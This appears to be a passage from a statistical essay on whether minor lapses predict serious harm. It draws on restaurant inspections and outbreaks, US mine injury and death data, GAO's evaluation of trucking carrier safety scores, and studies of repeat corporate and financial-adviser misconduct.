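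*Study assesses link between inspection results and outbreaks*, from Food Safety News, describes a Finnish study of outbreaks from 2015 to 2018. The researchers found no major differences in earlier inspection grades between restaurants that had outbreaks and those that did not, though the restaurants with outbreaks had received better grades for hand hygiene and work clothes. Among institutional caterers, a group that includes central kitchens, those with outbreaks had earlier received worse grades for cleanliness and for the upkeep of premises and equipment, but not for temperature control.

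### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Suppose a violation doubles the odds of an outbreak, and inspectors cite it at a fifth of ordinary restaurants. In a study the size of Miami's, we would expect it at about 15 of the 76 controls and 17 of the 51 cases, a difference too small to be significant at the usual 5% level. So the failure to find a link in Miami doesn't rule out a doubling of the odds.

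Chance can also make an inspection item look like a predictor when it isn't one. Tennessee's inspection form has 13 critical items. If the items were independent and none predicted outbreaks, a researcher who tested each one separately would still have a 49% chance of finding at least one significant result. Miami's vermin result, with a confidence interval that starts at 1.1, could easily be this kind of false positive.

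The scores varied widely from one inspector to another. Among the 190 Tennessee inspectors who made at least 100 visits, the strictest gave an average score of 69 and the most lenient 92. That 23-point spread is more than three times the gap between cases and controls in Seattle. Jones and colleagues thought real differences between regions could explain little of the variation in scores. Kaplan (1978), in *On the Effectiveness of Restaurant Inspection Frequencies*, had already complained that health departments often failed to calibrate inspectors against one another. This noise in the scores pulls the averages of cases and controls closer together. Irwin and colleagues probably avoided some of it by matching on district, since a case and its controls would often have had the same inspectors. The Tennessee comparison used a statewide average instead.

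Inspection scores also go out of date. In Finland, the median gap between the inspection and the outbreak was more than seven and a half months. Tennessee restaurants that scored below 60 gained an average of 16 points at the next routine inspection. Part of that gain must be regression to the mean and part must come from restaurants fixing problems, but either way a very low score is a limited guide to the kitchen's condition six months later.

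Unreported outbreaks distort the comparison mainly when the chance of detection depends on the restaurant. If health departments missed outbreaks at random, the main effect would be fewer cases to study. Even with twenty hidden outbreaks for every known one, only about 2% of Tennessee's restaurants would have a hidden outbreak in a given year, too few to distort a control group much. But an illness that strikes one diner in twenty produces ten sick people among 200 customers and only one among 20, and a single sick person doesn't count as an outbreak. Hedberg and colleagues noted that size was the only factor consistently linked to outbreaks in Seattle, Los Angeles and Miami. Larger restaurants serve more meals, which gives them more chances to cause an outbreak, but their outbreaks are probably also easier to detect.

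Detection also varies between health departments. In *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*, Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024) accounted for how local agencies handle customers' complaints before judging whether publishing inspection grades helps, because complaints affect how many outbreaks are detected.

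*Beyond the Audit Score* (King, 2026) describes a Michigan restaurant where 36 people caught closely related strains of *Salmonella* between 2008 and 2019. The cases were so scattered that investigators took years to connect them to the restaurant. Until then, it could have served as a control in a study like the one in Seattle, even though inspectors had already found problems with its cleanliness and management.

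### Specific violations and total scores

The results may be mixed because total scores include too many violations that have nothing to do with illness. If so, lapses close to the cause of harm should predict outbreaks even where total scores don't. Tennessee's records make this plausible. None of the 12 violations that inspectors cited most often was critical, and the top three concerned floors, walls and ceilings, and surfaces that don't touch food. Yet 44% of inspections with a score above 80 included at least one critical violation. Kaplan called the demerit points "semi-arbitrary" because nobody had derived them from data on food poisoning.

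The case-control results only partly support the idea. In Seattle, the temperature violation predicted outbreaks more strongly than the total score did, but the total score also predicted them. In Los Angeles County, researchers linked outbreaks and similar incidents to incorrect food storage and the reuse of food. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* also reports an association between incidents there and low total scores. In Miami, the number of critical violations was no better a predictor than the overall result.

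Minnesota offers a closer test, because Petran compared inspections item by item and knew what had caused each outbreak. Eleven violations were significantly more common at chain outlets that had outbreaks than at those that didn't. (Petran calls these comparisons "relative risks", but they compare how often inspectors cited a violation in the two groups, not how often restaurants had outbreaks.) Nineteen of the 22 chain outlets with outbreaks had norovirus, a stomach virus that infected workers often pass on through food. If violations closer to the cause are better predictors, the best predictor should be a failure to keep sick workers out of the kitchen.

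| Violation at routine inspections | Outlets with norovirus outbreaks | Outlets without outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sick workers not kept away | 2% | 3% |
| Bare-hand contact with food | 11% | 5% |
| Food not kept cold enough | 36% | 17% |
| Improper cooling methods | 11% | 2% |
| Poor handling of single-use items | 15% | 2% |

Bare-hand contact violations were more common at the outlets with outbreaks, which fits the theory, but sick-worker violations were not. Two of the other violations that were more common there concern cooling and cold storage, which should hardly matter for norovirus because viruses don't multiply in food. Petran suggested that such violations reflect weak management in general. If so, a lapse can help predict an outbreak without causing it.

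Inspectors may have been unable to see the lapse that mattered most. When investigators visited Minnesota restaurants because of a norovirus outbreak, they recorded the sick-worker violation 66% of the time, compared with about 1% at routine inspections of the same restaurants. Workers come in ill only on some days, and an inspector on a routine visit may not ask about illness, while an investigator who suspects norovirus will. Treating the investigators' reports as the restaurants' safety records would therefore introduce detection bias.

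The list of eleven violations also calls for some caution. About 50 items were in use in Minnesota, so two or three would look significant by chance alone. Eleven is well above that, but Petran's tests counted repeated inspections of one outlet as separate restaurants, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Petran then tried the method in Maricopa County, Arizona, comparing 17 chain outlets that inspectors had visited over suspected food poisoning with 17 nearby outlets that had no such visit. Only plumbing faults and poorly maintained premises were significantly more common in the first group, and neither is on the Minnesota list. This doesn't strongly refute the list, because the comparison covered few restaurants and used suspected illness instead of confirmed outbreaks, but it does leave the list without validation outside Minnesota.

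Some outbreaks could not have been predicted from violations in the kitchen. Barfblog's *Pay attention to food sources* (2016) reproduces a summary of Petrona Lee and Craig Hedberg's study of a large *Salmonella* outbreak at a single restaurant chain in Illinois. They compared 23 outlets linked to the outbreak with the chain's other outlets, 106 in all. The two groups had similar demerit points, both overall and for handwashing and cross-contamination. The evidence pointed to fresh produce that was already contaminated when it arrived from an approved supplier, which restaurant inspections aren't designed to catch. Choosing controls from the same chain was a sensible way to hold menus and company rules constant, but the result is little evidence about outbreaks that begin with a restaurant's own mistakes.

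A 2026 review by researchers in Minnesota and Helsinki is more optimistic. The University of Minnesota's *Restaurant inspection data could help prevent foodborne illness and outbreaks* reports that restaurants with outbreaks more often had a history of violations involving sanitation, hygiene, handwashing and cross-contamination across multiple studies. Henderson (2026), in *Better Use of Restaurant Inspection Data Could Help Prevent Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*, reports that the findings varied, and that more than 3,000 US agencies keep inspection records in formats that are hard to combine. Larger pooled datasets would help with the small numbers, but they would not remove differences in how inspectors in different counties mark restaurants.

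Some newer work predicts inspection results instead of outbreaks. Hal King describes a system that used web searches and location data to find restaurants whose customers later looked up symptoms of food poisoning. Inspectors were more than three times as likely to judge these restaurants unsafe as the ones they picked by existing methods. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* notes that restaurants in Finland with minor breaches at one inspection were more likely to have major ones at the next. Both results can help a health department decide where to send its staff, but a major breach is still a lapse, and most restaurants that commit one will not have a known outbreak that year.

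Hal King proposes that restaurant companies look for clusters of violations that together could make people ill, such as poor cooling combined with poor cold storage, instead of relying on total audit scores. He draws on a CDC analysis of the causes of 2,677 outbreaks. He acknowledges that those data cover only investigated outbreaks, not restaurants as a whole.

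## Following whole industries: mines and trucking companies

The restaurant studies started from outbreaks and looked back at earlier inspections. In a cohort study, researchers record the lapses of every firm in a population, then follow all the firms to see which ones fail. The strict industry described earlier was an imaginary cohort. This design is the most direct way to answer a forecaster's question because it fills in all four cells of the table, so researchers don't need a base rate from another source. The records also date from before anyone knew which firms would fail, so nobody can have searched those firms' files more thoroughly than the rest.

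Studies that follow a whole industry have difficulty finding enough failures. If one firm in a thousand fails each year, following 1,000 firms for five years will turn up about five failures. US mining and trucking regulators keep records on a large enough scale for such studies, but explosions like the one at Upper Big Branch are too rare even in those records. So researchers count more common outcomes, such as truck crashes or years in which a miner died at a given mine. Their results apply to disasters only if the same lapses lead to both disasters and these more common outcomes.

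### Heinrich's triangle

Much of the research on mines tests a claim from the 1930s. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents in which nobody was hurt. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes two ideas that grew out of Heinrich's claim. One is that small incidents outnumber serious ones by a regular ratio. The other is that the two have similar causes, so a company that deals with the causes of small incidents will also have fewer deaths.

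Both ideas are in dispute. According to Yorio and Moore, the safety writer Fred Manuele argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any smaller incident as a warning. Another critic pointed out that Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. Researchers who looked for a fixed ratio in health care found none, though others have found regular proportions elsewhere. A study of British railways found that near misses and accidents had similar causes, but other work suggests that minor and fatal accidents have different causes.

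Even with an exact ratio, we would not know whether small incidents foretell serious ones at a particular firm. Suppose ten firms together have 3,000 no-injury incidents, 290 minor injuries and 10 major injuries, as Heinrich's ratio implies. The totals would be the same whether the firms with the most small incidents had all ten major injuries or none. Yorio and Moore similarly object that earlier researchers took their ratios from pooled data on many workplaces, whereas managers apply the triangle to a single workplace.

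The shape of the triangle also depends on what firms have to report. For each year in which a mine had a death, Yorio and Moore's data contain about 149 injuries that led to lost working days, 71 milder injuries that needed medical treatment, and only 33 incidents without an injury. The bottom layer is narrow because US mines have to report only serious kinds of no-injury incidents, such as an unplanned roof fall or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes.

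### What the size of a mine explains

Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and compared the incidents at each mine in one year with whether anyone died there the next year. They found 668 mine-years with a death. A mine-year is one mine observed for one year. The deaths occurred at 574 mines, about 2% of the total. The average mine was active for roughly eight of the 13 years, so about 0.3% of mine-years had a death.

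Mines where someone died had reported far more incidents in the year before the death than other mines, but most of the difference disappears after controlling for hours worked. The first two columns of figures below compare the average mine in the year before a death with the average mine in other years. The last two give the odds ratio for a death after one extra incident, first without controls and then controlling for hours worked and the other three kinds of incident.

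| Incident | Number before a death | Number per hour worked | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 9 times as many | 1.7 times | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with working days lost | 10 times | 2.1 times | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 10 times | 1.7 times | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Incident with no injury | 15 times | 6.7 times | 1.08 | 1.02 |

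Large mines have more exposure. In the model with controls, a mine with ten times the hours had nearly six times the odds of a death. The two middle rows, with odds ratios of 1.01, are no longer distinguishable from no effect. For a mine at the average risk of 0.3%, an odds ratio of 6.63 would mean a risk of about 2% after a disabling injury, which might justify sending a team of inspectors. An odds ratio of 1.37 would mean a risk of about 0.4%.

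The fall from 6.63 to 1.37 may overstate the effect of size, because Yorio and Moore controlled for the other kinds of incident at the same time as hours. If a badly run mine has more incidents of every kind, controlling for three of them removes part of the fourth's predictive value. Another of their comparisons avoids this problem by controlling for hours alone. Mines whose workers lost more than 100 days to injury in a year had 17 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none, and 2.7 times the odds after the control for hours. The remaining difference is still substantial, although Yorio and Moore chose the 100-day cut-off after trying several groupings, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is.

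The study did not control for the type of mine. Nearly half of the 27,446 mines dug sand and gravel, usually in the open, while about three-quarters of the no-injury incidents were falls of rock from a roof or working face. A report of a roof fall may therefore show little more than that the mine is underground, where work is more dangerous anyway. This could explain some of both the remaining odds ratio of 1.02 and the large gap per hour worked in the table's bottom row.

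### Severe injuries at coal mines

Poplin, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancing severe injury surveillance*, did allow for whether a mine was underground. They studied US bituminous coal mines from 1996 to 2006 and graded injuries on a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), counting grades 3 and above as severe. Their raw results fill in the table that a file of disasters leaves half empty:

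| Previous year | Death | No death | Risk of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injury | 13 | 140 | 8.5% |
| No severe injury | 182 | 15,673 | 1.1% |

The risk ratio is 7.4 and the odds ratio is 8.0. After Poplin and colleagues controlled for the number of employees and for underground work, the odds ratio dropped to 2.02 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.46). This adjusted ratio applies to each doubling of the number of severe injuries plus one, such as an increase from no severe injuries to one, or from one to three. Underground work by itself tripled the odds of a death.

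So a severe injury at a coal mine probably does mean a higher risk of a death there the next year. But it is a poor warning sign, because 93% of the mine-years with a death followed a year without a severe injury. A severe injury is also far more serious than a lapse. When Poplin and colleagues counted injuries of every grade, the odds ratio fell to 1.08 and was not statistically significant. The severe category probably also contains some deaths, since it includes 42 injuries graded untreatable. To that extent, the study shows that a mine that has had one death is more likely to have another.

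Poplin and colleagues also read the accident reports for the 13 cases in which a death followed a severe injury. In six of them the two events had similar causes, such as rock falling from the roof. They took this as evidence that severe injuries and deaths arise from the same conditions. But rock falls are common underground, so some matches would occur by chance. To judge whether six is a lot, we would need to know how often the causes of accidents at one mine match from year to year when nobody dies.

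### A second look at the mines

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, repeated the exercise with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. Deaths occurred in 413 mine-years, with the 29 deaths at Upper Big Branch counted as one mine-year. This time each model controlled for hours worked but included only one kind of incident.

Disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the earlier study, were no longer a statistically significant predictor of deaths (odds ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.54). The other kinds of incident now were, though each extra one raised the odds by only 2% to 4%. The two results for disabling injuries are compatible, because the earlier estimate of 1.37 lies inside the later interval. Still, Yorio and colleagues acknowledged that the changes cast doubt on a systematic relationship. The second study is also not an independent check on the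 first, since both cover 2006 to 2012 and draw on the same federal database.

They also looked at what happened after a death. In the following year, a mine reported 67% more near misses (their term for the no-injury incidents), while the number of injuries did not change significantly. The most likely explanation is that people became more willing to report. If so, detection bias can affect even a cohort study, because a mine that has had a death reports more near misses, and a later death there will then seem to follow a rise in them.

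Yorio and colleagues also cite research that found the opposite relationship. Most US states with low rates of non-fatal injury have high rates of fatal injury, and some studies of construction and commercial aviation have linked fewer reported incidents to more deaths. One proposed reason is that pressure to keep the numbers low leads people to hide problems. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that a plant's injury rate does not effectively predict its risk of a catastrophe, though a single refinery cannot establish that. A possible middle position comes from a review of 23,000 serious incidents, which found that small incidents help explain the causes of severe ones, but only when both involve the same type of hazard.

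### When a citation prompts a repair

Citations measure safety lapses more directly than injuries do, because inspectors issue them for rule violations whether or not anyone gets hurt. *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) compared the citations at more than 13,000 US mines in one year with the injuries and illnesses those mines reported in the next. It controlled for the number of employees, average hours per employee and the previous year's injuries.

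Injuries were slightly lower after each additional citation, and the size of the drop depended on the rule cited. If citations were a sign of trouble ahead, more citations should have been followed by more injuries.

| One extra citation for | Change in next year's injuries, 2003–2005 | 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| Unsafe conditions or not following a plan | −0.8% | −0.2% |
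| High negligence or reckless disregard | −1.0% | −0.3% |
| Not having a required safety plan | −4.5% | −4.8% |
| Not checking for hazards | −4.4% | −5.8% |
| Not investigating or correcting after an incident | −18.5% | −10.1% |

A citation for failing to investigate accidents may make a mine safer, even though the failure itself wouldn't. The citation is a sign that something is wrong, but it also makes the mine's owner do something about it. Drawing on earlier work, Yorio and colleagues explain that the owner has to fix the hazard the inspector found, and may then check compliance with other rules and pay more attention to safety in general. They add that a citation for a missing plan or inspection can teach managers how to prevent accidents, whereas a citation for one unguarded machine only gets that machine fixed.

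These two effects can cancel out. Suppose mines with a certain violation would have 25% more injuries than other mines if nobody intervened, and correcting the violation cuts their injuries by 20%. They would then have the same number of injuries as other mines (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). A researcher who followed the whole industry would find that the violation did not predict injuries, even though it was a real precursor and the inspectors were right to act on it.

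The study cannot show that this is what happened. Regression to the mean would also lower injuries after a bad year, and controlling for the previous year's injuries may not remove all of it. The largest effect is for a type of citation that inspectors issued only about once in every 50 mine-years. The model also gives each mine its own underlying level of injuries, so it partly compares a mine with itself in other years. That is sensible for judging whether enforcement works, but it hides much of the difference between mines that are cited every year and mines that rarely are, which an insurer would want to know.

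To measure the danger of a violation separately from the benefit of correcting it, researchers would need mines where inspectors had not acted on the same violations. Such mines are hard to find in the US because the law requires inspectors to visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. The weak links in the other mine studies are therefore best read as estimates of the risk that remains after a regulator has responded to lapses, and they may understate the risk in an industry where nobody responds.

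### Testing 754 trucking rules

The broadest test of whether particular lapses predict harm is *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The report examines a scoring system that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) uses to decide which trucking and bus companies, known as carriers, to warn or investigate.

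The scores come mainly from roadside inspections. The FMCSA gives each violation a weight from 1 to 10 based on how dangerous it is thought to be. It adds up a carrier's weighted violations from the past two years, counting recent ones more heavily, and divides the total by the number of inspections or vehicles. It then ranks the carrier against others with a similar amount of data. Each carrier can get separate scores for six areas, including unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance, and a seventh for past crashes. Carriers with very high scores in certain areas, or fairly high scores in at least four, count as high risk.

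GAO rebuilt the system with data on 314,757 carriers. It took violations from December 2007 to December 2009 and counted crashes over the following 18 months. Of the 754 rules it could examine, 593 had been broken by fewer than 1% of carriers, too few to test. GAO tested the other 160 or so in 24 statistical models. Only 13 violations predicted crashes in at least half of the models, and only speeding and driving without a seat belt did so in all 24.

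Violations of the 593 rules that GAO could not test may still predict crashes. Some of these rules may forbid very dangerous behaviour that carriers rarely engage in, or that inspectors rarely catch. A seat belt does nothing to prevent a crash, so the seat-belt result probably arises because drivers who don't wear one take other risks, or work for firms that don't supervise them closely. Like the cooling violations at Minnesota restaurants, this lapse probably predicts harm without causing it.

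The violations added little to GAO's ability to predict crashes. GAO built a simple model from three facts about each carrier: its size, the type of truck it ran and whether it had crashed in the first period. When comparing a carrier that later crashed with one that didn't, the model ranked the first as riskier about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the violations raised that to about 77%.

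Categories of violations predicted crashes better than most single rules did, at least when GAO compared carriers in groups. The table shows crashes per 100 vehicles over the 18 months for carriers scoring above and below the level at which the FMCSA intervenes.

| Category | Above the level | Below the level |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Breaking limits on driving hours | 6.6 | 3.6 |
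| Vehicle maintenance | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Driver fitness | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Past crashes | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Carriers with bad scores for unsafe driving crashed twice as often per vehicle as the others, while those with bad scores for driver fitness, which covers such things as not carrying a medical certificate, crashed less often. A record that combined both kinds of lapse would predict crashes less well than unsafe driving alone.

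### Large fleets and small fleets

The FMCSA's method classified 7,201 carriers as high risk, and 39.0% of them had crashes during the follow-up. GAO objected that the agency might spend its time investigating more than 4,000 carriers that had none.

GAO blamed this partly on limited data. About two-thirds of the carriers had fewer than four vehicles, and one more violation changes the rate of a carrier with five inspections 20 times as much as that of a carrier with 100. GAO tried a stricter standard that scored carriers only if they had at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. This flagged 6,007 carriers, and 67.1% of them had crashes.

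| | FMCSA's method | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers flagged as high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Average vehicles per flagged carrier | 21 | 46 |
| Flagged carriers that crashed | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| Other scored carriers that crashed | 31.6% | 45.2% |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles, flagged | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles, other scored carriers | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Fleet size explains most of the apparent improvement from 39.0% to 67.1%. The newly flagged carriers' vehicles were no more likely to crash than those of the old group, but there were more than twice as many per carrier, which gave each carrier more chances to have at least one crash. About 66% of all carriers with more than 20 vehicles crashed during the follow-up, whatever their scores.

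If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a carrier has at least one is

P(at least one crash) = 1 − e^(−rate × vehicles)

A firm with five trucks and the flagged carriers' rate of 8.4 crashes per 100 vehicles has about a 34% chance of at least one crash in 18 months. A firm with 50 trucks and a lower rate of 3.6 per 100 has about an 83% chance. Judging a scoring system by the share of flagged firms that crashed would therefore favor a system that flagged the larger firm, even though its crash rate is lower.

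GAO's stricter standard identified high-risk carriers somewhat better. Vehicles of the carriers it flagged crashed 2.8 times as often as those of other scored carriers, compared with 2.4 times under the FMCSA's method. It is also more practical, because the carriers it flags accounted for 19% of all crashes, up from 10.5%, and one visit to a large firm can affect many trucks. But it would score only 14% of carriers, half as many as the FMCSA's method.

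Differences in size distorted the results in opposite directions in the two industries. In the mines, researchers counted incidents without dividing by hours worked, so large mines had more incidents and more deaths, and the link between the two looked stronger than it was. The FMCSA divided by vehicles or inspections, but this gave extreme rates to carriers with very little data. Among carriers with a score, those with fewer than 20 vehicles were more than three times as likely as larger ones to exceed the threshold for unsafe driving. Many of these small firms then had no crash, partly because they had so few trucks on the road, and this made the scores look like worse predictors than they were.

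Statisticians have a standard remedy for extreme rates, which GAO also tried. It pulls each firm's rate towards the industry average, and pulls hardest where there is least data:

estimated rate = (α + crashes) ÷ (β + vehicles)

Here α ÷ β is the industry average, and a larger β gives that average more weight. Suppose the average is 4 crashes per 100 vehicles, with α = 1 and β = 25. A firm with one truck and one crash has a raw rate of 100 crashes per 100 vehicles, but its estimated rate is 2 ÷ 26, or about 7.7 per 100. A firm with 200 trucks and 16 crashes has a raw rate of 8 per 100 and an estimated rate of 17 ÷ 225, or about 7.6 per 100. The two estimates are nearly equal, but the small firm's is much less certain. The method prevents absurd scores, but it doesn't make up for the lack of data on small firms, and in GAO's tests it did not make violations much better at predicting crashes.

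### Group risk and individual firms

The FMCSA had already answered similar criticism in March 2012, after analysts at the bank Wells Fargo questioned how well its scores predicted crashes. The agency said that, as a group, carriers with bad scores for unsafe driving or driving hours had crash rates 3.0 to 3.6 times as high as carriers with no bad scores. In July the analysts published a second study, of 4,600 carriers with at least 25 vehicles and 50 inspections each. They found that scores in the same two areas explained at most about 7% of the variation in crash rates.

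Both findings can be true of the same firms. Averaging over hundreds of carriers cancels out most of the luck in their records, so a modest difference in underlying risk shows up clearly. For a single carrier over 18 months, luck can outweigh that difference. GAO accepted that high-risk carriers crashed more often as a group, but argued that the FMCSA should judge its scores by how well they predict crashes at individual carriers, because it uses them to decide which carriers to investigate.

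That standard is too demanding if it requires most flagged carriers to crash. A five-truck firm with the flagged group's crash rate has a 66% chance of getting through 18 months without a crash, even if the agency has measured its risk perfectly. So not all of the 4,393 flagged carriers that didn't crash were flagged by mistake, and the follow-up data can't show which ones were. Some may also have improved because the regulator contacted them. The FMCSA and its state partners carried out more than 35,000 investigations and warnings in the 2010 fiscal year, most of which fell within GAO's follow-up period.

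Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the system, and in 2015 ordered the FMCSA to take trucking companies' scores off its public website. In its 2017 report, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement*, the Academies' panel judged the system's structure reasonable and its way of choosing carriers for attention defensible, but found that many details rested on expert opinion that nobody had sufficiently tested against data. The panel recommended developing a statistical model to estimate from the data how strongly each violation reflects a carrier's underlying safety, and adopting the model if it performed well.

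The FMCSA tried such a model and decided against it in 2023, partly because it tended to pick out small carriers with few inspections. In November 2024 the agency announced a revision of the existing system. The revised system still ranks carriers by their violations, but it merges similar violations, gives each a weight of 1 or 2 rather than using a ten-point scale, and smooths out the jumps in score when a carrier changes comparison groups.

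The remaining uncertainty matters more for some uses of the score than for others. An insurer that covers thousands of trucks can charge high-risk carriers more and expect to be right on average, since those carriers crash more than twice as often. An agency can use the scores in the same way to choose which carriers to visit first. The uncertainty matters more when a regulator closes a firm, because the owner of five trucks loses a business on evidence that is mostly about other firms. GAO warned against relying on such limited data to decide whether a carrier is fit to operate. The FMCSA proposed a rule in 2016 to use inspection data in those decisions, and withdrew it the following year.

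## Whether minor corporate offences predict serious ones

Seat-belt violations predicted truck crashes, even though an unfastened belt can't cause a crash. A lapse may physically cause harm, as worn brakes can, or it may show how a firm acts when following a rule takes money or effort.

If lapses matter only as causes, a mine's ventilation faults raise its risk of an explosion but its unpaid overtime does not, and fixing the ventilation removes the danger. If lapses are signs of a disposition, a company that falsifies its accounts may also be more likely to neglect safety, and fixing one fault leaves most of the risk in place. People who treat a small broken promise as a warning of a large one assume such a disposition. Records of corporate misconduct provide a better test of this assumption than accident records, because careful firms also have accidents.

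### How common offences are

In a 1979 study for the US Justice Department, Marshall Clinard, Peter Yeager and their colleagues examined 582 of the largest US corporations, 477 of them manufacturers. They compiled the enforcement actions that 24 federal agencies took against these companies in 1975 and 1976. More than 60% had faced at least one, so having an offence on record did little to distinguish one company from another.

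Clinard and Yeager graded violations as minor, moderate or serious, and usually treated paperwork breaches as minor. The table sorts the manufacturers by the number of actions they faced.

| Actions in two years | Manufacturers, all violations | Manufacturers, serious and moderate violations only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 177 | 255 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 |
| 2 to 5 | 130 | 100 |
| 6 to 20 | 58 | 16 |
| 21 or more | 12 | 4 |

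The average manufacturer faced three actions, but 177 faced none and 38 faced at least ten. If actions had fallen on these firms at random, about 23 would have faced none, and probably no firm would have faced ten or more. Twenty manufacturers, about 4% of the total, accounted for roughly 40% of the serious and moderate violations. Size and line of business explain some of this concentration. Large corporations made up less than half of the sample but faced over 70% of the actions, and the car, drug and oil-refining industries accounted for almost half of all violations.

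Of the 300 manufacturers with any violation, 222 had a serious or moderate one. Many of the 300 may be in the group only because of a serious violation, so these figures are not good evidence that minor offenders go on to commit worse offences. A fair test would need minor violations from an earlier period than the serious ones, but these totals combine both years.

Later research has also found that a few firms commit a large share of offences. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that each covered at least five years. In one, on 567 Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals, the 11% with 40 or more violations committed about a third of the total. Another, *Pinpointing persistent polluters*, examined companies that the Environment Agency pursued in England between 2000 and 2016. Kluin and colleagues report that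 528 of these 2,952 companies committed half of the 4,866 violations. The other 2,424 companies, 82% of the total, had only one violation each on record.

### Financial advisers who offend again

Some of the best evidence on repeat offending concerns people instead of firms. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers all of the about 1.2 million US financial advisers registered with the industry's regulator between 2005 and 2015. It counts six of the 23 kinds of disclosure in advisers' public records as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, final regulatory penalties and departures after allegations.

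About 7.3% of advisers had a misconduct record, and 27% of those had more than one disclosure of misconduct. To see how many repeat offenders chance would produce, Egan and colleagues used the average adviser's yearly risk of 0.6% and the 3.6 years for which they could typically follow an adviser after a first offence:

1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 = 2.1%

The comparison is slightly unfair because the 27% covers whole careers. But even over 11 years, the average length of an adviser's experience, chance would produce only about 6%.

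Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct in a given year. This held when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Because the average includes past offenders, the difference is larger when they are compared only with advisers who had clean records: they were nearly seven times as likely to commit new misconduct. Even so, an adviser with a record had only about a 3% chance of new misconduct in a year, and advisers with clean records committed roughly two-thirds of new misconduct.

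The risk also fell with time, from 11% in the year after an offence to about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. Some of the early figure may come from single episodes that led to several complaints, but that could hardly explain why the risk in the ninth year was still more than twice the average.

A misconduct record is informative partly because most advisers don't have one. Egan and colleagues contrast advisers with doctors, whose yearly malpractice rate is similar, at about 1%. Malpractice affects more than half of US doctors at some point, so a single case is much weaker evidence that a doctor is bad.

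The median settlement was $40,000, so the advisers' offences were not minor lapses. Egan and colleagues found similar patterns when they counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised activity, but this links serious offences to other serious offences. Repeat offenders also tended to commit the same kind of offence again. The study is strong evidence that advisers who have harmed customers are more likely to do so again, but it doesn't test whether minor lapses such as sloppy paperwork come before fraud.

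### When the offender is a firm

A firm with 1,000 advisers, each at the average risk, has a 99.8% chance of at least one new case of misconduct in a year, so knowing that a large firm has an offence on its record is almost no help in prediction. Its rate of offending is more useful, and Egan and colleagues found that this rate persists. When the share of a firm's advisers with new misconduct was one percentage point higher in one year, it tended to be a third of a point higher in the next.

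That persistence could come from whom the firm hires, even if working there makes nobody's conduct worse. After misconduct, 48% of advisers left their firm within a year, and 44% of those who left found another job in the industry in that time. Those who did tended to move to firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records.

A firm can also change in ways that a person can't, for example by replacing its managers. One study that Kluin and colleagues reviewed linked a change of chief executive to fewer antitrust offences. Another followed 4,036 Dutch inland shipping companies and found a small group that consistently had many violations, but found no such group among individual ships. Perhaps bad management affected whichever ships a company ran, or the companies in that group had more ships.

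### Repetition without escalation

Escalation means that offences become more serious over time, while repetition means only that they continue. Several studies in the review found that firms with past violations were more likely to have later ones, but very few examined how serious the offences were. Most of the studies covered only one or two types of offence, and most of the rest combined all types into a single total.

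Studies of individual regulators also can show whether firms reoffend, but not whether minor offences lead to serious ones. Ghilagaber (2017), in *Environmental recidivism in Sweden*, followed about 9,000 firms after a fine to see how long they complied with environmental rules. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues tracked whether US manufacturing plants cited for a serious safety violation broke the same standard again over the next ten years.

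Minor offences might predict grave ones simply because some firms offend more often, even if no firm's offences are becoming more serious. Suppose that 2% of every firm's offences are grave. A firm that commits one offence a year then has a 2% chance of committing a grave one in a given year, while a firm that commits ten has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10).

This works only if the share of offences that are serious is similar from firm to firm, and there are reasons to doubt that. One study of antitrust offences in the review found that a measure of an industry's profitability was associated with a larger number of minor violations but fewer serious ones. Another found that different factors predicted serious and minor environmental violations. If minor and serious offences arise under different conditions, counting the minor ones may direct attention to the wrong firms.

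Simpson and Schell (2009) came closer to testing whether one violation leads to more. They studied workplace safety violations at 55 paper, oil and steel companies. Companies with more past violations than others also had more later, but over time each company tended to commit fewer offences after a violation. If lapses drew companies into steadily worse behaviour, they should have committed more. A simpler explanation is that some companies have more violations than others year after year, and that each company improves somewhat after inspectors catch it, as mines seem to.

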